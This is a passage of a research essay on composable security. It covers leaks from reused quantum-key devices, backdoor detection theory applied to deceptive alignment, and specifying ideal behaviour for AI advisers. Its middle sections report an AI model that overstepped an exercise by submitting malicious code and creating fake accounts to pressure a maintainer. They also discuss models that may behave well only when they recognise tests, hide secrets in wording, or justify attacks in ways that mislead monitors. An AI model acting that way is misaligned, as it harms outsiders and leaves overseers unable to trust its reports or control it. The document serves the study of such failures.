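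Real devices are noisy, so a protocol has to tolerate some errors. Eve can supply devices that are less noisy than she claims and use the difference to hide the leak.

### Aborts and impostors

Even if Alice never published another test result, the device could leak information by making the protocol fail. In an abort attack, the device reads some bits of the day 1 key as a binary number N and follows the protocol until day N + 2, when it deliberately fails the test. If the bits are 101, binary for 5, the protocol aborts on day 7. Eve may not need to see the abort message, because she might notice that Alice and Bob have no new key that day.

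This is slow because each extra bit doubles the longest possible wait. Leaking ten bits could take until day 1,025. Curty and Lo describe a faster version, in which each later run aborts or succeeds depending on one bit of the key. This version would leak 128 bits in 128 runs, but about half the runs would fail, which Alice and Bob would probably notice.

An impostor attack is possible when Alice shares keys with several people. In Barrett and colleagues' example, a merchant uses her device to receive Bob's credit card number. The next day, Eve poses as a customer and creates a key with the merchant. The device hides information about Bob's key in the test results, which the merchant sends to Eve as the protocol requires. Encrypting the results doesn't help, because Eve is the intended recipient.

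### Why composition fails

The attacks don't contradict the claim about a single use. At the end of day 1, Eve knows almost nothing about the key, as the definition guarantees. But the device still holds information about it, and the definition covers only what happens before anyone uses the device again.

An environment working with Eve can tell two real runs from two ideal keys. It receives the day 1 key as one of Alice's outputs and chooses the rounds in which the device will leak it. On day 2, it compares the roughly 1,000 leaked bits in Alice's published results with the key. In the real world, all of them match. In the ideal world, the key is random and the simulator has to make up Alice's published results without access to it. The probability that all the bits match is then about 2^(−1,000), so the environment's advantage is almost 1. Two runs with the same devices therefore don't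 emulate two ideal keys, even if a single run with new devices emulates one.

The composition theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to a reused device. The theorem treats each run as a separate copy of the protocol, but a reused device can carry memory from one run to the next, and the definition for a single run leaves that memory out. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the reuse of untrusted devices "cannot be universally composable", meaning that no guarantee can cover every later use of a device that has stored a record of its secrets.

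The failure requires an untrusted device that remembers a secret and later produces outputs Eve can observe. Barrett and colleagues note that some protocols do compose if users can trust the devices to have no memory, even if they trust nothing else about them. Memory within a run isn't a problem, since the analysis by Zhang and colleagues allows each measurement to depend on earlier ones. If a secret only has to be kept until an election result becomes public, users can safely reuse the devices afterwards.

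### Partial defences

Barrett and colleagues considered several countermeasures, none of which fully solves the problem.

| Countermeasure | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Only Bob supplies quantum signals and publishes results; his measuring device receives nothing from outside | Eve can't send new instructions to that device | Leaks she programmed in advance; aborts; impostors |
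| Encrypt the test results with a key the users already share | Eve can't read them | Aborts; impostors |
| Also use several measuring devices per person and shorten the final key | The key should survive the exposure of one device's data | Impostors; no full proof |
| Keep the privacy-amplification function secret | Eve can't compute the key directly from leaked raw data | The raw data still leaks over many runs |
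| Destroy or permanently isolate devices after one use | Restores universal composability | Cost; safe disposal |

Using several devices addresses abort attacks because each device holds only its own part of the raw data. With four devices each, Alice and Bob would give up about a quarter of the key. If any run aborted, they would have to stop using all the devices for as long as the old keys had to remain secret. Barrett and colleagues conjecture that this scheme is secure if Alice and Bob create keys only with each other.

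Even if Alice and Bob keep the privacy-amplification function secret, the protocol gives them no additional permanently secret bits once Eve has all the raw data. The secrecy of the key then depends entirely on the shared secret they used to choose the function.

Alice and Bob could also limit how often they use the devices. Suppose they trust each other, use the devices for at most 1,000 runs and destroy them after the first abort. If Eve learns only whether and when an abort happened, she gets about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10). Privacy amplification might remove that much, though Barrett and colleagues left the analysis to future work.

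Disposing of a used device is also difficult. Keeping it isolated takes up shielded laboratory space indefinitely, and destroying it may not be safe, since Eve could have built it to change its chemical composition according to the bits it recorded.

Curty and Lo propose buying devices from several vendors. Suppose Alice and Bob have three pairs of devices and at most one pair is corrupted. They create a key with each pair, join the three keys, and use privacy amplification to shorten the result to two thirds of its length. The final key is then independent of anything the corrupted pair stores, so it doesn't matter what those devices leak later. To deal with untrusted computers, Alice and Bob split the data among several machines, fewer than a third of which may be corrupted.

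This defence also works against impostors, but it again requires some trust in the devices. The guarantee fails if every vendor works for Eve or if they all use the same component from one supplier.

### Results since the attacks

In his 2021 thesis, *Prospects for device-independent quantum key distribution*, Ernest Tan concluded that this method seemed unlikely to guarantee security against devices an adversary had designed. He suggested using it with devices from a trustworthy source, so that users don't have to verify exactly which measurements the devices perform. Given enough time between runs, devices that aren't actively malicious might not retain significant memory. The CHSH test would then mainly protect against faults and some kinds of hacking.

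Tan and Nahar (2025), in *Incorporating device characterization into security proofs*, study a related problem for quantum key distribution in general. They consider a device that first has to pass a certification procedure and then creates many keys. Their analysis allows people to use each key before the device creates the next one. If a bad device passes certification with probability at most ε₀, and run j has security error εⱼ, then the total error after n runs is at most

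**ε₀ + ε₁ + … + εₙ.**

For example, if ε₀ is one in a million and each of 1,000 runs has an error of one in ten billion, the total error is at most 1.1 in a million. Tan and Nahar outline a proof that the whole procedure is composable, provided the devices' memories are cleared between runs. A fully formal proof would also need a way to represent such devices in the framework.

Leaving the device unused for a while could clear its memory if the only memory effects are physical disturbances that fade with time. But a hidden memory chip would keep its data however long the device went unused. Certification, like an offline watchdog, can't catch a device that turns malicious only after it is certified, so Tan and Nahar have to exclude such devices by assumption. The sum of errors shows that repeated use can be safe, but only for devices whose memory users can control.

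Experiments have meanwhile made single-use security much more practical. In *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) linked two trapped atoms through up to 100 km of optical fibre. At every distance they tested, the results were good enough to produce a secure key given enough rounds. An earlier experiment that accounted for a limited number of rounds had used only 3.5 metres of fibre.

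Over 11 km of fibre, Lu and colleagues collected about 1.2 million rounds in 624 hours, with a CHSH score of 2.61. They estimated that these rounds would yield about 135,000 bits of secure key. Both atoms were in the same laboratory, with the fibre wound on spools. Later that year, *An asymmetric atom-photon architecture for device-independent quantum key distribution over 25 km* (2026) presented a design based on a trapped ion.

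These experiments don't remove the problem of reuse. If Alice and Bob had to discard their devices after each run, the 11 km experiment would have used up two atom traps and 26 days of operation for about 17 kilobytes of key. That is enough to encrypt a few pages of text with a one-time pad, which uses one bit of key per bit of message.

### AI agents with memory

No source here applies these attacks to AI, but AI agents that keep notes between tasks raise a similar problem. Suppose the hiring adviser learns one company's private salary ceiling and later writes a report for a competitor. The adviser could hide the figure in its choice of words, even if it had no other way to contact the competitor. A competitor that knew how to decode the wording would be in the same position as Eve posing as a customer. Checking that the adviser leaked nothing during the first task would not prevent this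 later leak.

Unlike Alice, the company running the adviser can usually delete the agent's notes and start the next task from the same saved model, because the notes are files on computers the company controls. But the company would also have to find any information the agent had left in documents or code it might reread, and avoid training the model on confidential tasks. Without the notes, the adviser would also have to learn each client's needs from scratch.

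The comparison covers only secrecy. The CHSH test works on untrusted devices because a key only has to be random and secret, and a high score is evidence of both. No comparable score exists for an adviser's recommendations.

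## Can tests or inspection show that a model hides a second behaviour?

No test like CHSH exists for an AI model's advice. But a company that trains a model can read every number inside it and run the same saved copy as often as it likes, so testing or inspection might expose a model that behaves well on most inputs and badly on a few.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, treats detecting a hidden second behaviour as a problem about backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a program or model that a trigger switches on. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a backdoored model with a deceptively aligned one, which works out what its developers are training it to do and does it well unless it finds clues that it is no longer in training.

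| Backdoors | Deceptive alignment | The hiring adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Behaves well everywhere | Always recommends the better candidate |
| Backdoored model | Behaves well in training and otherwise elsewhere | Recommends the better candidate unless the case looks real |
| Trigger | A clue that training is over | A job advert dated after the adviser's training |

An attacker plants an ordinary backdoor on purpose, whereas deceptive alignment would arise from normal training. The analogy therefore treats the training process as the adversary. Training may not really be an adversary, but the comparison lets researchers apply theorems about what a defender can and can't find.

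### Reading the weights

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that a trainer can plant some backdoors that leave a model looking honestly trained to any efficient inspector, even one who has all the weights. Someone with a secret key can then change the model's answer by slightly altering an input. The theorem depends on cryptographic assumptions, and it doesn't imply that every backdoor is this well hidden.

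Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out two limits of the 2022 result. The backdoors that survive inspection of the weights are in networks with only one hidden layer, and an inspector with unlimited computing power might still find them. Their own theorem removes both limits for networks that meet these conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a table of random numbers, which compresses it, and training leaves this layer unchanged.
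- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink the differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels.

The dishonest trainer changes only how it draws the random numbers for the first layer, and keeps the same training data and procedure for updating the later layers. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, no inspector can tell a backdoored model from an honest one with an advantage much above √(m/n). For a layer that turns a million numbers into 100, that is about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This guarantee is weaker than the usual cryptographic one, which allows only a negligible advantage, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that achieves a small advantage of this kind. Even so, an auditor who examines a single model will learn almost nothing about whether it has a backdoor.

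The backdoor is a secret pattern that its owner can add to any input to make a different input that the model treats as nearly identical. The owner could use this to get something past a system that should have flagged it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find two different inputs that the model treats as anywhere near that similar. In one experiment, on a single layer that turned 100 numbers into 10, the secret pattern produced an output of size 1.6 × 10^(−10). The smallest output found by three search algorithms without access to the pattern had size 0.03.

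A certificate of training like Liu and Sharma's wouldn't expose this backdoor, because it checks the updates made during training, and the trainer plants the backdoor before then by choosing the starting numbers. Users could prevent this by generating those numbers in a public coin toss, for the same reason that repairing a subverted hash requires randomness drawn after the code arrives.

The theorem doesn't cover the large language models in use today, which normally adjust their first layer during training. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, 2024 work on backdoors in language models requires even the honest models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits. The 2026 backdoor is also narrower than the one in the hiring example, because it makes two inputs look alike, whereas the hiring backdoor makes an adviser recommend the wrong candidate. These theorems rule out an inspection method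 that works for every model, but inspection might still work on a particular model that nobody designed to resist it.

### Checking each input as it arrives

Static detection means looking for a backdoor before anyone uses the model. Run-time detection means examining the model together with the input it is about to act on, to determine whether that input is a trigger. This should be easier, because the defender doesn't have to find the trigger. The subverted password program, for example, responded to a secret string that random testing would almost never hit, but an intruder has to type that string to use the backdoor, so a run-time defender would have it to examine.

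Goldwasser and colleagues had already described a run-time defence against their own kind of backdoor, which averages the model's answers over many small random changes to the input. It works only if the model satisfies a smoothness condition. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, dropped that condition and studied run-time detection as a game. The functions in the game answer 0 or 1, as an adviser does when it chooses between two candidates. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. The game runs as follows:

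1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from some class F, such as all the functions that networks of a certain size can compute.
2. Chance picks the trigger x*, a random input from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. The two functions must disagree on x*, but they may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
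4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender can read the full description of the function it received and see its answers on random inputs. It must then accept the input as normal or reject it as a trigger.

In the analogy, D is the training distribution, f is the cooperative model and f* is the deceptive one. A defender can win half the time by guessing. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

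The defender never receives a trusted copy of f to compare with and needs to know only which class f came from, whereas watchdogs and reverse firewalls rely on a specification of the honest code. The game therefore fits trained models better, but a defender who wins it will still accept the original adviser's recommendations, even if that adviser already prefers weak candidates.

### Why the trigger has to be random

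If the attacker could choose the trigger, nothing would distinguish the original function from the backdoored one, because the attacker could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original.

The order of the steps also matters, as an example adapted from Christiano and colleagues shows. Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1 to 1,000, and each function in the class returns 1 on exactly one of them. The attacker chooses the function that returns 1 on 17, and then 402 is drawn at random as the trigger. The backdoored function must disagree with the original on 402, so it must be the function that returns 1 there. The defender, given a function and an input, can reject whenever the function returns 1 on that input. This fails only if the random input or the trigger happens to be 17, so the defender wins 99.9% of the time.

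Now suppose the attacker sees the trigger, 402, before choosing the original function. It can choose an original that answers 1 on 402 and a backdoored function that answers 1 on some other random number instead. Whichever function the defender receives, it has one special number in a random place and comes with an unrelated random input. With a small adjustment for coincidences, the two cases look exactly alike, so no defender can win more than half the time.

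### How often the two functions may disagree

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. It roughly determines how many examples someone needs to learn a function from the class. In the example with 1,000 numbers, it is 1 because no function in the class outputs 1 on two inputs. ARC notes that for neural networks it is similar to the number of weights.

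Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence any defender can achieve is

**max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),**

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/VC(F).

To see why defence fails when ε is larger, suppose D draws from 20 files and the class contains every possible pattern of answers to them. The attacker tosses a coin to set each original answer, then reverses the answer for the trigger. The new list still looks like 20 coin tosses, so the defender can't tell which answer changed, or whether any did. Here ε is 1/20 and the VC dimension is 20.

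When ε is small enough, the defender can win by using distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, together with ensembling, which means combining the predictions of several models:

1. Collect the suspect function's answers to a sample of random inputs.
2. Train a new model on those answers and ask it about the input under suspicion.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh samples, and take a majority vote.
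4. Reject the input if the majority disagrees with the suspect function.

The sample must be large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably contains no backdoored answers. Suppose f and f* disagree on one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs then has about an 18% chance of containing a disagreement, so most of the new models learn from data that fits the original function perfectly. If the VC dimension is 100, the best learning method mispredicts the original function on at most about 0.05% of random inputs, so the vote nearly always recovers the original answer and exposes the trigger. But if the VC dimension is a million, 200,000 examples are too few to learn from, and a much larger sample would probably include backdoored answers.

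### Why the defence may not transfer

ARC's post first argues that a deceptive model that survived training should have an ε small enough for the defence to work. If the model differed from a cooperative one more often than the theorem allows, the bad behaviour would keep appearing during training, which would remove it. This argument assumes that training data grows in proportion to the number of weights.

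Even so, ARC doubts that distillation with ensembling would catch deceptive alignment. The 0.05% error rate in the example is an average over random inputs, so it applies to the trigger only because the trigger was chosen at random. A deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, and the new models could err on exactly those inputs even if they rarely err elsewhere.

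The new models also come from a kind of process the defender has reason to distrust. Suppose the company trains 20 advisers on the old adviser's answers to past cases. If ordinary training tends to produce advisers that behave well only while cases resemble the training cases, all 20 may recommend candidate B when a real case arrives. The vote then matches the suspect adviser's recommendation, and the defender accepts it.

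The defence is a form of regularisation, which favours normal functions over strange ones. It works in the game because a function that reverses its answer on a few arbitrary inputs is strange. ARC worries that deception might not be strange in this sense. Planning towards a goal is a general strategy, so a method that favours general strategies might select a deceptive planner over a model with many separate good habits.

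### Defenders with limited time

The learning method behind the theorem takes exponential time, so a real defender would need a faster substitute. Christiano and colleagues show that one exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. But they prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which ARC describes as essentially as expressive as neural networks. That proof assumes one-way functions exist, and that someone can efficiently scramble a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from.

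The attacker's original function computes random-looking answers from a secret key. Once the attacker sees the trigger, it makes a reduced key that works on every other input and reveals nothing about the answer on the trigger. It then writes the opposite answer for the trigger into the program and scrambles the result. An efficient defender can read the whole program and is given the trigger, but does only negligibly better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because the functions disagree on just one input.

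Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything so precise. However, trained networks are already hard for people to understand, which ARC regards as an informal kind of scrambling. Developers have one advantage over the defender in the game because they can watch the training process. A defender who had the attacker's original key could easily spot the wrong answer. Records of the data and of the model's earlier versions might help developers in a similar way, although nobody has shown how to use them for this.

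A defence can also examine how a function reaches its answer. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, and their example uses a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input. Suppose the original and backdoored trees have at most 1,000 endpoints each, and disagree on at most one uniformly random input in a trillion. Because disagreement is so rare, the trigger must pass through at least 20 questions in at least one of the trees. A random input has less than a 0.1% chance of needing 20 questions in the original, so the long path is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore check an input by running the tree on it once and counting the questions.

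For a deceptive model, the equivalent would be to find the part of the network that detects the end of training and notice when it becomes active. This wouldn't depend on retraining or on a randomly chosen trigger. But researchers have few examples of such defences, and simple versions can fail. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input, in which every component receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the time. A defender looking for unusual activity in any one component would miss the backdoor.

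### Choosing the adversary's limits

ARC writes that in this approach "an unconstrained adversary will always win", but that any particular constraint may be unrealistic. Both main theorems may assume an unrealistic adversary. The adversary in the positive result may be too weak, because training need not produce a second behaviour with a random trigger. The one in the impossibility result may be too strong, because training has no secret key and doesn't normally adapt to the defender's method, unless developers train the model against their own detector. The theorems therefore don't settle whether developers could detect a deceptively aligned model.

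Chakraborty and colleagues also had to limit their adversary. They restricted replacement code to specious subversion, and could justify this by arguing that a manufacturer wants to pass its customers' tests. The limit on ε has a similar justification, since training tends to remove bad behaviour that appears often. The random trigger has no such justification. Christiano and colleagues adopted it to break the symmetry between the two functions, and they identify it as the flaw in the analogy.

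ARC suggests other ways to break the symmetry. The game could require the original function to come from a dataset, or limit the attacker's computing power. It could also let the attacker choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of work to check. For the hiring adviser, the condition might be that every detail of a file fits the records of a real company, which testers would struggle to fake. Another version would show the defender every step of the attacker's computation, to model developers who can observe training.

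### Models that recognise tests

Current models provide some evidence about behaviour that differs between tests and real use. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to someone's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

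*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises of the same general kind. It measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and what reasons the model gave in its written reasoning when it didn't try.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
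|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5. They were also much more likely to write that the exercise might be a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's training may have made the newer models generally less likely to attack outsiders, or they may hold back only when they recognise a test.

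The attack rates alone can't separate these explanations. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises an exercise as a test, and attacks in 60% of the others. If it recognises 99.5% of the exercises, its overall rate will be 0.3%, the same as Mythos 5.1's. A model that recognises 90% and attacks in 3% of the rest would have the same rate, and so would one that recognises none and attacks in 0.3%. Running thousands more exercises of the same kind would measure the 0.3% more precisely but wouldn't show which of these models produced it.

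Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the cause. The reasons in the table offer some support for better alignment, since the newer Claude models mostly said they declined because an attack would be harmful or out of scope. But a model that believed it was being watched might give the same reasons. GPT-5.5 scored zero but mainly cited practical barriers, so it might attack if the task were easier.

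Written reasoning may also understate how often a model suspects a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down, according to tools that examine a model's internal activity. The 2% figure for Mythos 5 and the higher figures for its successors could therefore be too low.

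Tests can also overstate bad behaviour, because a model that thinks the people it is attacking are simulated may attack more readily than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in such tests as important evidence, partly because some models state that they are in a simulation even when they are in real use.

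Watching a model work can reveal behaviour that asking it what it would do misses. In a replay of the July incident, the researchers edited the summary that Mythos 5 used to keep track of its progress. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Once they had added about four, the model usually said, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

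This difference between answers and actions can arise without a secret trigger or a plan to deceive. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have carried over well to direct questions and less well to long, difficult tasks. An auditor who relied on interviews would miss the second behaviour whatever its cause.

Run-time monitoring could catch what earlier tests miss, but it can fail if the monitor relies on the model's own account of events. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but many real developers use such files. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor probably would not have flagged the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable. A monitor that checked only whether the model had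 created false identities or sent code to an outside project wouldn't depend on the model's explanation.

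## What would the ideal world be when nobody can write the specification?

People can describe false identities, or code sent to an outside project, well enough in advance for a monitor to look for them, but nobody can describe in advance what good advice looks like in every case. A simulation definition compares a system with an ideal functionality, so a definition for an AI adviser needs something else to fill that role. Researchers have described a few candidates, including a rule that marks each output acceptable or not, a trusted human, and a close imitation of that human. Most of them weren't writing about simulation definitions, so treating their proposals as ideal functionalities is an interpretation.

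### Wrong specifications for honest code

Specifications are hard to get right even for simple tasks and trusted programs. The one-time pad encrypts a message by combining it bit by bit with a random key of the same length. The standard security proof shows that the ciphertext is statistically independent of the message. Maurer (2012), in *Constructive Cryptography*, points out that a bank relying on this proof could still lose money. An attacker who flips certain bits of the ciphertext flips the same bits of the decrypted message, and could change the account number on a transfer without reading it. If the message is either "Yes" or "No", the ciphertext's length also reveals which one was sent.

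The proof is correct, but it doesn't establish what the bank needs. Maurer instead proposes stating exactly what the pad starts from and what it produces. The pad turns a shared secret key and a tamper-proof channel into a secure channel that leaks the message's length.

Ideal functionalities are statements of this kind, and cryptographers often get them wrong. For example, Garay, Kiayias and Zhou, in *Sound and Fine-grain Specification of Ideal Functionalities*, cite four papers on digital signatures from 2001 to 2005 whose formulations needed revision or contained errors. They propose writing a small functionality for each property of a task and then combining these into one. Applying this method to signatures and oblivious transfer exposed shortcomings in earlier definitions.

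The method depends on someone being able to list the properties, and people disagree about what the list should contain for AI. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, one of the researchers behind the undetectable backdoors, first hoped to apply cryptography to alignment. In December 2025, Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* quoted her doubts about defining alignment by human values, which "seem to be a moving target". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that researchers often disagree about which object they are trying to align and which properties it should have. On one conception, an AI is aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it, so aligning it just means making it more competent. An adviser could meet that standard while helping a user commit fraud.

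Some of the infrastructure around AI systems is easier to specify. *MAGIQ* (2026), for example, uses UC ideal functionalities to analyse a system for governing groups of AI agents. But a functionality that specifies the rules agents must follow doesn't define good advice.

### A predicate for acceptable answers

An analyst could avoid describing the whole task by assuming a rule that judges each answer. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework on such a rule. In this framework, any chatbot, classifier or agent is an AIOracle, with a learning phase that turns data into a model and an inference phase that turns a prompt and context into a result. The context can include the developer's instructions, stored documents and the output of other programs. The rule is a predicate φ that takes the prompt, context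 and result, and returns 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless.

Villa and colleagues argue that nobody can implement the predicate φ, because no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose system. If a user asks when the next meeting is, "the one after your current meeting" is correct but useless. φ also depends on who chooses it. Without regulation, this is mostly the developer, and if the developer wants a model to teach that elephants can fly, φ will accept that answer.

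The framework uses φ in two games. The completeness game describes ordinary use:

1. The system learns from data drawn from everything available.
2. An efficient program that hasn't seen the model chooses a prompt and context.
3. The model produces a result, and φ judges it.

A system is p-complete if φ accepts the result with probability at least p, whichever program chose the prompt and context.

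The security game adds an adversary, who always chooses the prompt. Depending on the version of the game, the adversary may also read the model, alter the training data, choose the context or try out queries first. The adversary wins if φ rejects the result, unless the win is trivial. Training a model to say that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can would be trivial. The adversary's advantage is

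**Adv = Pr[adversary wins] − (1 − p).**

A system is secure if no efficient adversary has an advantage above some small ε. Suppose an adviser is 95% complete, so up to 5% of its answers may be bad without any attack. An attacker who gets bad answers 30% of the time then has an advantage of 0.25.

Now suppose the adviser always recommends the weaker candidate. For the hiring task, φ rejects every answer, so p is 0. The adversary always wins, but its advantage is 1 − 1 = 0 because nobody can make this adviser any worse, so the adviser counts as perfectly secure. The value p = 0 in the completeness game reflects the failure, but it would be the same whether the adviser was hostile or hopelessly incompetent.

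This follows because Villa and colleagues define security as protection from malicious actors "other than the model itself" and attribute the harm a model does without an attacker to its "inabilities". The framework therefore keeps the usual cryptographic roles, with the adversary outside the system.

A model that hides its second behaviour can do better in the completeness game, depending on the trigger. If the adviser misbehaves whenever a job advert has a date after its training, some efficient program will write such an advert, and p will be low. But if the trigger is a random 128-bit string that arose during training, a program that hasn't seen the model will almost never find it. The security game covers triggers that an outsider plants through the training data, since the outsider can use them later. If no outsider knows the trigger, an adversary could find it only by studying the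 model, which may be infeasible.

The predicate also checks one answer at a time, so it is a poor test of secrecy. In the sealed-bid auction, Bob may bid one more than Alice by chance, so no single result proves that he cheated. Likewise, if an adviser hid one client's salary ceiling in the wording of another client's report, every such report could look acceptable by itself. Villa and colleagues suggest making confidentiality one of the conditions in φ. This works if the report states the ceiling outright, but in a hidden leak the wording depends on the ceiling, and a single report can't show that.

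Villa and colleagues' framework does allow a kind of composition. If φ combines two conditions, such as being helpful and being harmless, a "creative" AIOracle can propose answers that meet one condition and a "boring" AIOracle can reject those that fail the other. By their theorem, the combined system is complete and secure for both conditions if each part is complete and secure for its own. But when the boring AIOracle rejects an answer, the user gets an empty result instead of a better one.

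For agents that act by writing programs, the design also needs the creative system to cooperate by writing code with enough structure and documentation for the boring system to verify that running it will be harmless. A hostile system could refuse to do this. The filter might still keep users safe, but they would have no code to run.

### As useful as Hugh

People often delegate work without defining what they want, because they know someone who understands it well enough. In 2014 Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the work on backdoor defence, asked whether a program could be useful in the same way. Arbital's *The steering problem* states the question for programmers who have black boxes that match a person's cognitive abilities, such as answering questions or learning from examples. Can they use these boxes to write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities?

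Christiano calls the human Hugh. Let H be a box that consults Hugh or simulates him, and let P be the program. For a task X, P is as useful as Hugh if:

**for every project that uses H to accomplish X, someone can efficiently turn it into a project that uses P to accomplish X.**

The new project shouldn't take much more time, computation or human labour than the old one, or have significant additional side effects.

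For example, suppose a company fills 50 jobs a year by having Hugh read the applications and recommend candidates. A replacement project might instead put every application into a standard format, ask P to compare candidates in pairs, and repeat each comparison three times. P would still be as useful as Hugh for hiring if the company ended up with equally good staff at a similar cost, and if the same were true of every other hiring project that used Hugh.

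With this definition, nobody has to describe everything Hugh does well. It also allows P to be better than Hugh, since a project may do more than X requires. But someone still has to decide whether the new project accomplished X. For hiring, that might mean comparing two groups of employees years later, and managers could disagree about which group was better.

Someone also has to define what it means for Hugh to be well motivated. Christiano's simplest answer is to require that, for any choice of Hugh, a program given boxes with Hugh's abilities be as useful as Hugh. The alternative is to define a well-motivated Hugh as one who wants the user's project to succeed, which relies on people's intuitive understanding of helpfulness.

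### Carrying uses over and attacks back

Christiano's comparison resembles UC emulation, since both compare a real program with a trusted ideal. But they run in opposite directions:

| | Start with | Must find |
|---|---|---|
| UC emulation | Any attack on the real protocol | An attack on the ideal functionality with the same effect |
| The steering problem | Any project that uses the ideal human | A project that uses the real program and accomplishes the same task |

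Emulation requires attacks on the real protocol to have counterparts in the ideal world, which limits the harm that the real protocol can add. The steering problem reverses the direction. It limits how much benefit people lose by using the real program, because uses available in the ideal world must have counterparts in the real one.

Emulation alone is too weak a requirement because, as Canetti, Kushilevitz and Lindell note in *On the Limitations of Universally Composable Two-Party Computation Without Set-up Assumptions*, a protocol that sends no messages and never produces an output securely realises every ideal functionality. The simulator, which acts as the attacker in the ideal world, may withhold the functionality's outputs, so it can reproduce the silence by withholding all of them. An adviser that never answered would pass in the same way. Cryptographers therefore also require the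 protocol to be non-trivial, meaning that if the real adversary corrupts nobody and delivers every message, the simulator must do the same, so the parties must receive their outputs.

Usefulness alone is also too weak. Suppose P recommends candidates as well as Hugh does, but reveals the company's salary ceiling to any stranger who asks. Every hiring project that worked with Hugh still fills its jobs with equally good people. Christiano's condition on side effects might exclude some of these leaks, but the definition includes no attacker who looks for them. Emulation does include one, because an environment could send the stranger's question and output 1 if the answer contains the ceiling. It would output 1 with P and 0 with a discreet Hugh.

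In cryptography, a single definition can provide both directions because emulation implies the composition theorem. Canetti's *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols* explains this theorem, under which every efficient use of the functionality carries over to the real protocol. For the one-time pad, Maurer writes an equation with the real system on one side and the ideal channel joined to a simulator on the other. The two sides behave identically in every application, so neither the users nor the attacker gains or loses anything if one replaces the other.

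An analyst could therefore put Hugh in the functionality's place and require the adviser to emulate him, but this would rule out improvements as well as failures. Suppose the environment has old hiring cases in which everyone now agrees who the better candidate was. It picks one at random and outputs 1 if the recommendation is right. If Hugh is right 80% of the time and the adviser 95%, the environment's advantage is 0.15, so the adviser fails the definition because it is right more often than Hugh.

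To allow differences that are improvements, the analyst would need a rule for deciding which ones qualify, and that rule would be most of the missing specification.

### Imitating a person

If the adviser must behave just as Hugh would, the ideal becomes perfect imitation. Nobody then has to define good advice, because Hugh's behaviour is the specification, and developers can collect examples of it.

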